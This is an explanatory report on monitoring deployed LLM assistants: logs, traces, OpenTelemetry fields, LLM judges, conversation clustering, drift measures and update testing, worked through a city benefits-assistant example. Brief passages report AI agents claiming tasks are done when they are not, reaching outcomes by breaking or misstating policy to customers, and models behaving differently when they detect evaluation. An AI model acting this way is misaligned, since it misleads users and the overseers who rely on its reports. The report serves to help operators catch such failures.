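# Monitoring deployed LLM assistants: technical logs, behaviour and user satisfaction

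## What operators monitor, and at which levels

Monitoring an AI assistant means collecting and examining records of its live use to check whether it still does its job. The assistants covered here run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The operator is the organisation that runs an assistant for its users. It may have trained the model itself or, as a bank, hospital or city might, rent one from another company.

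Operators monitor their assistants at three levels. At the technical level, they measure response time, errors, token use and cost. At the behavioural level, they track what users ask and how the assistant responds, including which topics come up, which requests it refuses and which policies it breaks. At the satisfaction level, they measure what users think of the service, whether users state it directly or the operator infers it.

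An answer can look fine at all three levels and still be wrong. Suppose a city's website has an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits from the city's published rules. A 45-year-old woman with no disability asks whether she can deduct her bus fares to medical appointments from her income when she applies for food assistance. Four seconds later, the assistant tells her that she can, and that the deduction brings her under the income limit. But only elderly or disabled applicants may deduct medical costs. The woman doesn't know this, so she clicks the thumbs-up and starts filling in the form. The rule in this example is modelled on one from California's food programme that *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) used in a test for benefits caseworkers.

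Such mistakes are fairly common. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models on 459 scenarios about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. On October 12, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%, even with web search and the chance to ask follow-up questions. Policy experts who studied the errors found that they clustered around local office procedures, recent rule changes and questions in which several rules interact. The woman's question is of the last kind because it depends on income, age and disability at once. Vals AI tested general-purpose models without an agency's internal documents, so an assistant that searches the right rulebook may well do better, but its answers would still need checking unless it were far more accurate.

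### The parts of an assistant

The language model is often a small part of the system. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) count the data sources, the serving machines, the surrounding application and the people who run the system as parts of it.

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the parts of the British government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits and visas. The user types a question into the user interface, which is the GOV.UK app. A guardrail is a rule, instruction or classifier that blocks, changes or redirects an input or output. GOV.UK Chat has one that blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes an answer, and another that checks the answer afterwards. Tools are functions that a model can call. GOV.UK Chat's model uses them to choose how to respond, depending on whether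 the user has said hello, wants personal advice or has a question that the guidance can answer. Retrieval searches for relevant passages of guidance and adds them to the model's input. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, including one to answer only from that guidance. Anthropic's Claude models write the text, on servers that Amazon provides.

The city's wrong answer could have started in almost any of these parts. Perhaps retrieval found a page about residents over 60. Perhaps it found the right page, but the model left out the condition, either by mistake or because the system prompt asked for short answers. The resident sees the same answer in each case. Naveed and colleagues point out that an operator has to assess retrieval and generation separately to know which failed.

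### Why testing before release is not enough

Operators test assistants before launch with offline evaluations, which use a fixed set of prompts outside live traffic. Suppose the city's evaluation had 500 questions, including the one about bus fares, and the assistant got that one right.

An assistant can give different answers to the same question. This is partly deliberate, since models usually pick tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the top-scoring token, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can still produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the sum, and fast servers choose that order according to the shape of the batch.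 When two candidate tokens score almost equally, those last digits decide which one is picked, and every later token may then differ. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), many services batch prompts from different users without telling them, so an answer can depend on who else is using the service at that moment. Passing an offline evaluation once therefore shows that the assistant can answer correctly, but gives little indication of how often it will.

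Users are also less predictable than test questions. In two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes users who phrased things in ways the assistant could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team responded by having the assistant ask clarifying questions. Controlled tests can miss problems like this, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently.

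Drift is a change over time in what users ask or in how the assistant responds. If the city raises its income limit in October, users' questions change within days, and an answer that passed the offline evaluation in September becomes wrong.

An operator can't assume that the model it tested is the one now answering users. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of hosted models change the weights (the learned numbers inside the model), the safety policies and the serving infrastructure while the address that an operator's software calls stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 such addresses from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities behind it. A jump counted as a suspected change if it was large both in absolute terms and relative to that address's history.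 The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 addresses, about 15% of those checked. They had no list of actual changes to compare with, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show whether answers got better or worse. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may also differ from the one the public is using.

### What each level records, and what it misses

At the technical level, operators monitor logs and traces. A log is a stored record of an event, such as a request, a response or an error. A trace links the records of every step in answering one request, with timings. GOV.UK Chat's problem at this level is speed. The Government Digital Service reported an average of 10.7 seconds per answer, which is slower than the team would like.

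The city's log entry for the woman's question shows a four-second response, a normal token count, a small cost and no error. If the city also stores the passages that retrieval found, an engineer who knew the rules could spot the mistake by reading the trace, but no alarm gives anyone a reason to open it. Naveed and colleagues call problems that harm users without causing a software error "silent failures". *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, it sometimes ignores that instruction. Tools that monitor only errors and response times don't detect the change, and weeks pass before anyone identifies the pattern.

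At the behavioural level, the operator looks at conversations. It sorts requests into query types, which are groups with the same purpose or subject, and measures how the assistant handles each type. Staff can't read everything, so operators also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels conversations. GOV.UK Chat has an accuracy of 90%, which the team assesses with subject experts and automated tools, and it answers 88% of questions within its scope. During its pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the guardrails stopped all of them.

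The woman's conversation is categorised as food assistance and recorded as answered, with no refusal or abuse. Operators will find the error only if a person or an LLM judge compares the answer with the city's rules. A judge that only checks the answer against the retrieved passage will approve it if the passage left out the condition.

Even a judge with the full rulebook makes mistakes, so operators need to measure them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations include a wrong answer about eligibility, and the judge flags 150 conversations, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, which is 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of real cases that the judge flags, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, which is 90 of 9,900, or under 1%. Even with this low false positive rate, most of the conversations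 that reach a human reviewer contain no error. This tends to happen when problems are rare, so a city should expect it if its assistant rarely gives wrong answers.

At the satisfaction level, operators monitor explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a survey answer, and implicit feedback, which operators infer from what users do or write next, such as rephrasing the question or giving up. In a survey of people who tried GOV.UK Chat in the app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. The team analysed 45 responses, out of 641 people with access, so the percentages would amount to 33 and 29 people.

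The city counts the woman's thumbs-up as a success. People with far more training also struggle to recognise a bad answer. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers, with four years' experience on average, 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food programme. Of these caseworkers, 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%. The correlation between how accurate the caseworkers thought the chatbot was and how accurate it was came to only 0.04. Caseworkers who answered comparable questions unaided got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points from that level. The researchers had asked everyone not to look anything up, so caseworkers in a real office might catch more errors, though a resident alone with her phone probably would not.

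Implicit feedback can mislead too. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was wrong, they asked follow-up questions less often (29% against 34%), moved on sooner (after 63 seconds against 71) and felt slightly more confident in their answers. This may be because the wrong answers to these questions were also the intuitive ones. An operator that took short conversations with few follow-up questions as a sign of quality would have drawn the wrong conclusion here.

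So the city may not learn of its error until weeks later, when the benefits office rejects the application, and only if someone connects the rejection to a chat on the website. The Open Data Institute (ODI) warns that misinformation in answers about public services can have severe and "likely invisible" consequences for the person who asked.

### The six NIST categories

Rao and colleagues instead divide monitoring into six categories, based on workshops and published papers, and acknowledge that the categories overlap. The three levels cover some of them well and others hardly at all.

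| NIST category | Question behind it | Coverage by the three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Mostly behavioural: accuracy, answer rate, drift |
| Operations | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Technical |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Satisfaction, with some help from the behavioural level |
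| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Partial: attacks within a conversation, unusual traffic |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws, regulations and directives? | Partial: breaches that appear in an answer |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | None |

Large-scale impacts are the most obvious gap in monitoring. If a city's assistant tells a thousand eligible residents that they don't qualify for a benefit, most of them will never apply, and the assistant's records won't show the missing applications. To detect this effect, the city would have to compare its chats with data from the benefits office, or survey people who never used the assistant.

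The gap in compliance is easier to overlook. Operators can learn from conversations that the assistant misstated a rule, but not whether the city may lawfully keep those conversations, or for how long. Security has a similar gap, since someone who tampers with the documents used for retrieval may leave every conversation looking normal. The bus-fare answer falls under functionality. It may also be a compliance problem if the law requires the city to give correct information, and it becomes a large-scale impact if it is repeated often enough.

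### Kinds of evidence

System records measure time, cost and failures exactly and can locate the step at which something broke, but they don't show whether an answer is true. Analyses of conversation logs can show what people ask and how often the assistant refuses, makes errors or breaks a policy, if the conversations are labelled correctly. Ratings show what the people who responded thought. Comparing them with an independent check of the same answers can also show how closely approval follows quality.

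An operator needs an experiment to learn whether a change caused an improvement. In an A/B test, the operator randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. The change probably caused any difference too large to be chance. New guardrails need more caution because a bad one can block people who need help. An operator can run a new guardrail in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. This shows what the guardrail would have blocked, but not how users would have reacted. In a staged release, the operator applies the change to a small share of traffic first and then to more, which limits the damage if it goes wrong.

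Incident reports can show that monitoring missed a failure, and sometimes which signal should have detected it. They are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because unnoticed failures go unreported. Reviews and field reports can describe what operators do and how common each practice is, but a common practice may still be ineffective.

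## System records: response time, errors, cost and traces

Technical monitoring starts with timed records of single requests and ends with an alert to an engineer. It works in six steps:

1. Developers instrument each component, meaning that they add code to record when it starts, when it finishes and whether it fails.
2. The application gives every request an identifier and passes it to each component that handles the request.
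3. Each component records its step as a span, a timed entry with details such as the name of the model. All the spans with the same identifier form a trace.
4. Monitoring software aggregates thousands of spans into metrics, such as errors per hour.
5. The operator sets thresholds for the metrics that matter most.
6. The software alerts the engineer on duty when a metric crosses its threshold.

Microsoft's developer guide *Monitoring Generative AI applications* recommends giving each session an identifier, as well as each request, so that staff can follow a whole conversation.

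### One question as a trace

Here is an invented trace of the woman's question about bus fares. The city pays $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Its input and output checks are small classifiers that run on its own servers, so they use no paid tokens.

| Step | Start | Duration | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 0.00 s | 0.15 s | – | – | – |
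| Retrieval | 0.15 s | 0.30 s | – | – | – |
| Model call: request the calculator | 0.45 s | 0.90 s | 3,000 | 50 | $0.0065 |
| Tool call: eligibility calculator | 1.35 s | 0.12 s | – | – | – |
| Model call: write the answer | 1.47 s | 2.30 s | 3,200 | 180 | $0.0082 |
| Output check | 3.77 s | 0.20 s | – | – | – |
| Whole request | 0.00 s | 4.00 s | 6,200 | 230 | $0.0147 |

The model can only write out the calculator's arguments (her income, her household size and her bus fares as a medical deduction). The application runs the calculator and returns the result to the model. It also has to resend the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question, so the city pays for the same 3,000 tokens twice.

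The two model calls take 3.2 of the four seconds, so faster retrieval would save little time. If the same question took 14 seconds tomorrow, the trace would show which step took the extra ten seconds.

The calculator subtracted the fares, which put the woman under the income limit. Every step in the table finished without an error and the arithmetic was right, but the model had given the calculator a deduction that she isn't entitled to.

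### From traces to alerts

Suppose 1,000 residents each ask the assistant a question one morning. It answers 940 of them in 4 seconds, 40 in 15 seconds and 20 in 60 seconds. The average response time is 5.6 seconds, which sounds fine.

Percentiles describe response times better than an average does. The median, or 50th percentile, is the time within which half of the requests finish, here 4 seconds. The 95th percentile is 15 seconds, and only the 99th, at 60 seconds, shows that some residents waited a minute. GOV.UK Chat's 10.7 seconds is an average, so it doesn't show how long users waited for the slowest answers.

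Slow requests also affect a larger share of people than of requests. If one request in 20 is slow, and the slow ones occur at random, a resident who asks five questions has a 23% chance of at least one long wait.

Many assistants stream their answers, showing the first words while the model is still generating the rest. Their operators also measure the time to the first piece of text, since that is when the user stops looking at an empty screen. This measure would be less useful to the city, because its output check needs the complete answer before the resident sees any of it.

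*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a rule from Microsoft's cloud that opens a high-severity incident if more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. The alert also lists the failures by type, which helps the engineer start investigating. In the paper's example, these include 52 failed calls to another service, 13 timeouts and 6 authentication failures caused by expired keys.

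The same rule would work better for a city at busy times than at quiet ones. With 500 requests an hour, a complete outage would trigger it in about two and a half minutes. At three in the morning, with ten requests an hour, a single failure would be 10% of the hour's requests and would wake an engineer unnecessarily, so the rule needs a minimum number of requests. It would also not trigger if the chat page broke and no requests arrived. Chen and colleagues describe monitors that check a service at regular intervals instead of waiting for users. The city could send its assistant a test question every minute.

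Microsoft's guide recommends separate metrics for each dependency, such as the model and the document store. If response times and the model provider's errors rise together, the engineer can check the provider first.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

Traces from different tools are hard to combine if each tool names its fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field a requirement level. The table lists the main fields for model calls and some for tools and retrieval.

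| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, such as chat; provider of the model |
| Required under a condition | Type of error, if the call failed; requested model and conversation identifier, if available |
| Recommended | Model that responded; input, output and cached tokens; reason the model stopped; temperature; name of the tool |
| Opt-in | System prompt; user's messages; answers; tool arguments and results; search query; retrieved documents |

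A trace can therefore meet the standard without token counts. Cost isn't one of these fields, so the operator has to calculate it from the token counts and the provider's prices.

By default, the software doesn't record text, because text takes up a lot of space and often contains personal data. Developers can choose to record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, as in a test environment. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span, so that the operator can let engineers see timings without letting them read conversations. Microsoft's guide, by contrast, includes prompts and responses among its recommended logs, provided that the operator anonymises and secures sensitive data.

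With default settings, the city's trace would contain all the timings and token counts above but nothing that reveals the mistake. The bus fares appear in the woman's message, the calculator's arguments and the answer. The trace includes these, and the list of retrieved documents, only if the city opts in. The city has to do this beforehand, because it can't recover text it didn't store.

Even then, the city may not have kept the trace. Microsoft's guide suggests collecting every error but only a sample of routine logs. This saves storage but loses the records of most requests that went wrong without an error. If the city keeps one routine trace in ten, there is a 90% chance that it has none for the woman's question when the benefits office rejects her application. OpenTelemetry's specification partly addresses this by saying that code that uploads text to separate storage should run whether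 or not the software keeps the trace.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *Open Source Hub*. Holloran (2026) wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* on December 4 that everything there still has the status "Development", which means that names can change. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists names that have already changed, such as "prompt tokens", which is now "input tokens". A cost chart that uses only the old name will miss the new records, and readers may mistake the drop for a saving.

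Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October.

### Token counts and retries

Two providers can report different token counts for the same work because they count cached input differently. Cached input is text, such as a long system prompt, that the provider has recently processed and kept for reuse, and many providers charge less for it. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens in the city's first model call are cached. Holloran explains that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, which would be 3,000, while Anthropic reports them in separate fields, so its input count would be 1,000. A chart that copied both numbers would make Anthropic's model look far cheaper than it is. OpenTelemetry's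 convention is to count all input tokens and list the cached ones separately, but the operator's software has to add the cached tokens to Anthropic's input count.

Retries can distort response times in a similar way. An overloaded provider may refuse a request, and the application then waits and tries again. Holloran warns that if the span covers only the successful attempt, the record shows one fast call. If the refusal and the wait add eight seconds to the woman's request, she waits 12 seconds, but the span for writing the answer still shows 2.3 seconds. The span should cover all the attempts.

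### What agents add

An agent is an assistant whose model chooses its own sequence of steps. If the city lets its assistant fill in and submit applications, one request might involve 30 model and tool calls instead of three. Naveed and colleagues warn that operators who monitor only the final response can miss loops, invalid tool arguments, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through unsafe actions.

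Loops are easy to find in a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace with one parent span for the agent and a child span for every model call and tool call. If the agent searches for the same form 20 times, 20 nearly identical spans appear under one parent. Loops also raise the cost quickly, because the application usually sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step. An operator can limit the number of steps and set an alert for requests that reach the limit.

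Incorrect arguments are easy to find only if the tool rejects them. A form that checks dates will return an error for February 31, but it will accept a date of birth with the day and month swapped if the result is a real date.

It is harder to notice when an agent gets the right result by the wrong steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success". The researchers ran three models on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark checks the outcome, such as whether the agent cancelled the right order. The researchers then gave an LLM judge the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript to check how the agent got there. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, such as breaking a rule or misstating it to the customer. The judge was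 GPT-5, also one of the models tested, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, although the researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand.

Ordinary traces would not have revealed most of this. Cao and colleagues point out that such logs record which tools an agent called and with what arguments, but not whether its actions followed the policy or its statements matched the data. An alert based on response time alone would have flagged GPT-5, which took 124 to 147 seconds per task, against 26 to 50 for the other two models, but completed the most tasks and wasted the fewest steps.

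An agent may also claim to have finished a task when it hasn't, a failure that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls "false success". For example, if the assistant tells a resident that it has submitted her application but the trace contains no call to the submission tool, software can detect the contradiction, provided the operator has stored both the answer and the trace.

### Version records and tests for model updates

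When a metric changes, engineers first need to know what else changed. OpenTelemetry has fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the agent version and the prompt name. Microsoft's guide adds the version of the deployed application. The city should also record which edition of its rulebook the assistant searched, or it won't know whether an answer from September was wrong when the assistant gave it.

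These records can't show changes that the provider makes without renaming the model, as happened in Anthropic's 2025 faults. To detect such changes, the operator has to test how the model behaves.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a procedure for testing an update before deployment. The operator writes a production contract, which lists required behaviours with a measurable threshold for each. The operator then sorts test prompts into risk categories, runs every prompt several times and compares each category's results with its threshold. If any category falls short, a compatibility gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of tests on database code and format structured data correctly 100% of the time, with no security violations.

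The categories matter because an overall score can rise while the riskiest answers get worse. Suppose 400 of the city's 500 test questions depend on one rule and 100 depend on several. The old model gets 380 of the first group and 85 of the second right, or 93% overall. The new model gets 396 and 72 right, or 93.6%. A city that looked only at the overall score would adopt the new model, even though the new model makes nearly twice as many mistakes on questions that depend on several rules, like the woman's.

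The researchers tried the procedure on seven Claude models, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. Authentication and database code stayed stable across models, but structured output often changed. For instance, one model wrapped its data in an extra layer, which could break software that expected the old format.

Their evidence of an unannounced update is weaker. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. But they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so the difference may have been chance.

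Chance is also the main difficulty in setting thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose theirs by intuition. A model that gets a question wrong one time in five has a 33% chance of getting it right five times in a row. To be 95% confident that the model fails on a question less than 5% of the time, the city would need 59 runs without a mistake.

Very strict thresholds cause the opposite problem. If each of 100 answers has a 1% chance of failing at random, at least one will fail 63% of the time, so a gate that required a perfect score would usually block a model that was no worse than the old one. The city can get more from a few runs by pooling the results. Running a hundred questions five times each gives 500 results, which should be enough to notice a fall from 85% to 72% in a category, though not to judge any single question.

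A gate can block only updates that the operator chooses to adopt. If the provider has already changed the model, the city can at best detect the change quickly by running its tests every night, then adjust its prompt or switch to another model. Engineers in Chen and colleagues' study often preferred rolling back because it was quick, but this works only if the provider still offers the old version. The city also has to keep adding test questions as residents ask about new topics.

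### Which faults leave an error, and why wrong answers don't

System records are most reliable for detecting faults that stop or slow the software, or change the resources it uses. In an outage, calls return errors. In a timeout, the application records that it stopped waiting. A broken tool produces repeated errors logged under its name, and a cost spike appears in the token counts. The records also show one fault in the text itself. If the model reaches its length limit, the recorded reason for stopping is "length" instead of "stop", so the operator can count answers that may have been cut short.

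Faults like these may account for most serious incidents. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the high-severity incidents, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid output from the model. The share for invalid output is probably too low, since they couldn't count failures that nobody noticed.

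Even so, the monitors missed many incidents. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Chen and colleagues give two reasons: nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from other kinds of service. Both may have improved since 2024. But Chen and colleagues also found that invalid output was often reported by users, and better monitoring of errors and response times wouldn't change that.

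The software treats a model call as successful if it returns text, and the error field gets a value only if the call fails. When the model wrongly told the woman that she could deduct her bus fares, the recorded stop reason was "stop", as it would have been after a correct answer. Retrieval scores, which measure how closely a document matches the question, might not have revealed the mistake either, because a page about medical travel for residents over 60 closely matches a question about bus fares to medical appointments. The usual tools for traces and metrics also provide no signal of regulatory compliance, according to *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026).

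OpenTelemetry has fields for evaluation scores, so the city could attach an accuracy score to each trace and set an alert on it, as it would for response time. A person or an LLM judge would first have to check the answers against the rules, which requires the text of the conversations. Tracing leaves that text out by default.

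## Analysis of conversation logs: what users ask and how the assistant behaves

An operator that stores its conversations soon has more than its staff can read. A model can sort them into query types, either by grouping similar conversations or by assigning each one to a category on a fixed list. Operators use grouping to find types that nobody thought to list. For example, if a city's list covers only food assistance, housing and childcare when the state announces a winter heating grant, grouping can show that residents are asking about the grant before anyone has added it to the list.

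### How clustering finds a new query type

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Software removes personal details, such as names, addresses and case numbers.
2. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, such as "The user asked whether renters can get the heating grant."
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share few words.
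4. A clustering algorithm groups vectors that lie close together. A common one, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.
5. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a name and a short description.
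6. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or users, because the description of a small group might identify someone.
7. Analysts compare the results with those from an earlier period.

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the prices of the time. Of that, $45 paid for a small model to read and summarise each conversation, so a city with a few thousand conversations a month would spend very little.

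The number of clusters matters more than the cost. If there are too few, conversations about the heating grant end up in a cluster about benefits in general, and if there are too many, they are split among several small ones. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a newer method in which several AI agents propose, merge and criticise clusters. The operator gives the agents a range for the number of clusters and a purpose, such as sorting by type of issue.

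Dropping small clusters can delay a discovery. If the city has 1,000 conversations in October and 7% concern the grant, those 70 conversations pass a minimum of 50. After the first week there might be only 18, and the software would drop them. The city could lower the minimum for internal use, but this would reduce privacy somewhat.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. In both tests Clio had the list of topics and only had to match its own clusters to them, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it finds unlisted topics. When the researchers withheld the list, they judged the results by eye. Most clusters were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up in one called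 "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". A new type of query could easily go unnoticed in a cluster like that.

Clio has nevertheless found things that Anthropic wasn't looking for. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after launching a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections, when it expected misuse but couldn't predict what kinds. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for detecting rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

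Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions, which a benefits assistant often gets.

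### Fixed categories, and why operators need both

To classify conversations, the operator writes a list of categories and a model assigns each conversation to one. OpenAI did this in its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al.). According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), OpenAI's software first removed personal details, then five classifiers, each with up to 333 possible labels, labelled each conversation. OpenAI published only results that combined 100 users.

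Fixed categories are better than clusters for counting. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. A housing cluster may therefore shrink because its boundary moved, even if residents ask about housing as often as before. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using classifiers to measure how common something is and clusters to see what each category contains.

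A fixed list is weak here because it doesn't include the heating grant. At best the classifier will assign these conversations to "other", or to the nearest category, perhaps housing, if there is no "other". Changing the list also takes work. *Taxi* (2026), a system for sorting the steps that agents take, can use a language model to assign steps to categories, but the operator has to rerun the model after editing the categories. Taxi can also define a category by a text pattern, which takes less computation when people use stable wording. Once the city knows about the grant, a search for its name would find most of the conversations about it.

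*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It analysed 14,653,926 interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Software clustered the interactions, then mapped each cluster to official US lists of occupations, work tasks and daily activities. Government services and civic obligations were over-represented by a factor of almost 20 compared with the time people spend on them. Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government consultations took place outside office hours. A city should therefore expect many questions when its benefits office is closed and nobody is available to correct a wrong answer.

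The city could also update its existing clusters. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) uses a language model to assign new concerns to existing clusters, split or merge clusters when needed, and describe the changes. It would be simpler to classify every conversation, cluster the ones labelled "other" each week, and turn any large new cluster into a category.

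Microsoft's semantic telemetry work uses models to label other properties of a conversation besides its topic. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) estimates satisfaction this way. In *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo rated expertise in 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot. It rated 64% of the users as novices in the subject, and Copilot's replies as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. The study included only conversations in which the user wrote at least twice, so that the model had enough text to judge, which excluded conversations where the user asked one question and left.

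### Measuring drift between two periods

With fixed categories, the city can compare months.

| Query type | September | October | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| Housing | 30% | 28% | −2 |
| Childcare | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Heating grant | 0% | 7% | +7 |

Total variation distance summarises the change in one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares:

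D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of query type i in the two months. The differences are 5, 2, 0 and 7, which add up to 14. The formula halves this sum because every point one type gains is a point another loses, so the distance is 7 percentage points. A distance of 0 means the two months have identical shares, and 100 points means they have no query type in common.

All of October's gain comes from the new type, but the distance alone doesn't show that, because it would also be 7 points if childcare had risen from 10% to 17% and nobody had asked about the grant. Jensen–Shannon divergence distinguishes the two cases. For each month, it multiplies each type's share by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the type's average over both months, and adds up the results. The divergence is the mean of the two sums. It is 0.036 with the heating grant and 0.008 with the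 rise in childcare, because a type that is absent from one month counts for more. Reading the table is still the easiest way to find the cause.

A falling share can also mislead. If the city had 1,000 conversations in September and 1,090 in October, about 600 concerned food assistance in each month, and the topic's share fell only because the total grew.

Small samples produce distances by chance. If the true shares were 60%, 30% and 10% in both months, and the city sampled 100 conversations from each, the distance would average about 7 points. With 1,000 conversations from each month, it would average about 2. Finer categories increase the distance that chance produces. With 1,000 equally common types and 10,000 conversations a month, it would be about 18 points. An alert on the total distance therefore needs a threshold based on what chance would produce. A separate alert for new types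 can be much more sensitive, because even in a sample of 100, seven questions about a grant that nobody mentioned last month are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The same formulas can measure drift in the assistant. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, ran the same prompt many times, grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated each group's share. They then changed the prompt and measured how far the shares had moved. The city could use the same method to compare answers to the bus-fare question before and after a model update. The distance would be 15 points whether the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 75% or rose from 75% to 90%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that such a measure doesn't determine whether a change is desirable, so someone still has to mark which answers are right.

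### Behavioural signals and their ambiguity

Operators also count events within conversations that may indicate trouble. Each has at least one harmless explanation.

| Signal | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant turned away a legitimate question | The request was harmful or outside its scope |
| Rephrased question | The first answer missed the point | The user was adding details or narrowing the question |
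| Abandonment | The user gave up | The user had the answer and left |
| Hand-off to staff | The assistant couldn't help | The case needed a person |
| Policy flag | The conversation broke a rule | The classifier misread harmless text |

Rephrasing is hard to interpret. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot found that friction between people and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. The Oxford group found that users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. This doesn't show that the refusals were mistakes, since users might push back just as hard against a correct refusal.

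Timing can help in interpreting abandoned sessions. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of an assistant run by the Chinese company Meituan (unrelated to Google's project), reports the share of sessions that end within five seconds and the share in which the user reads the whole response. The city's assistant takes about four seconds to answer, so a resident who leaves after five has had only about a second to read the answer. A resident who leaves after a minute may have read it and been satisfied, or may have given up.

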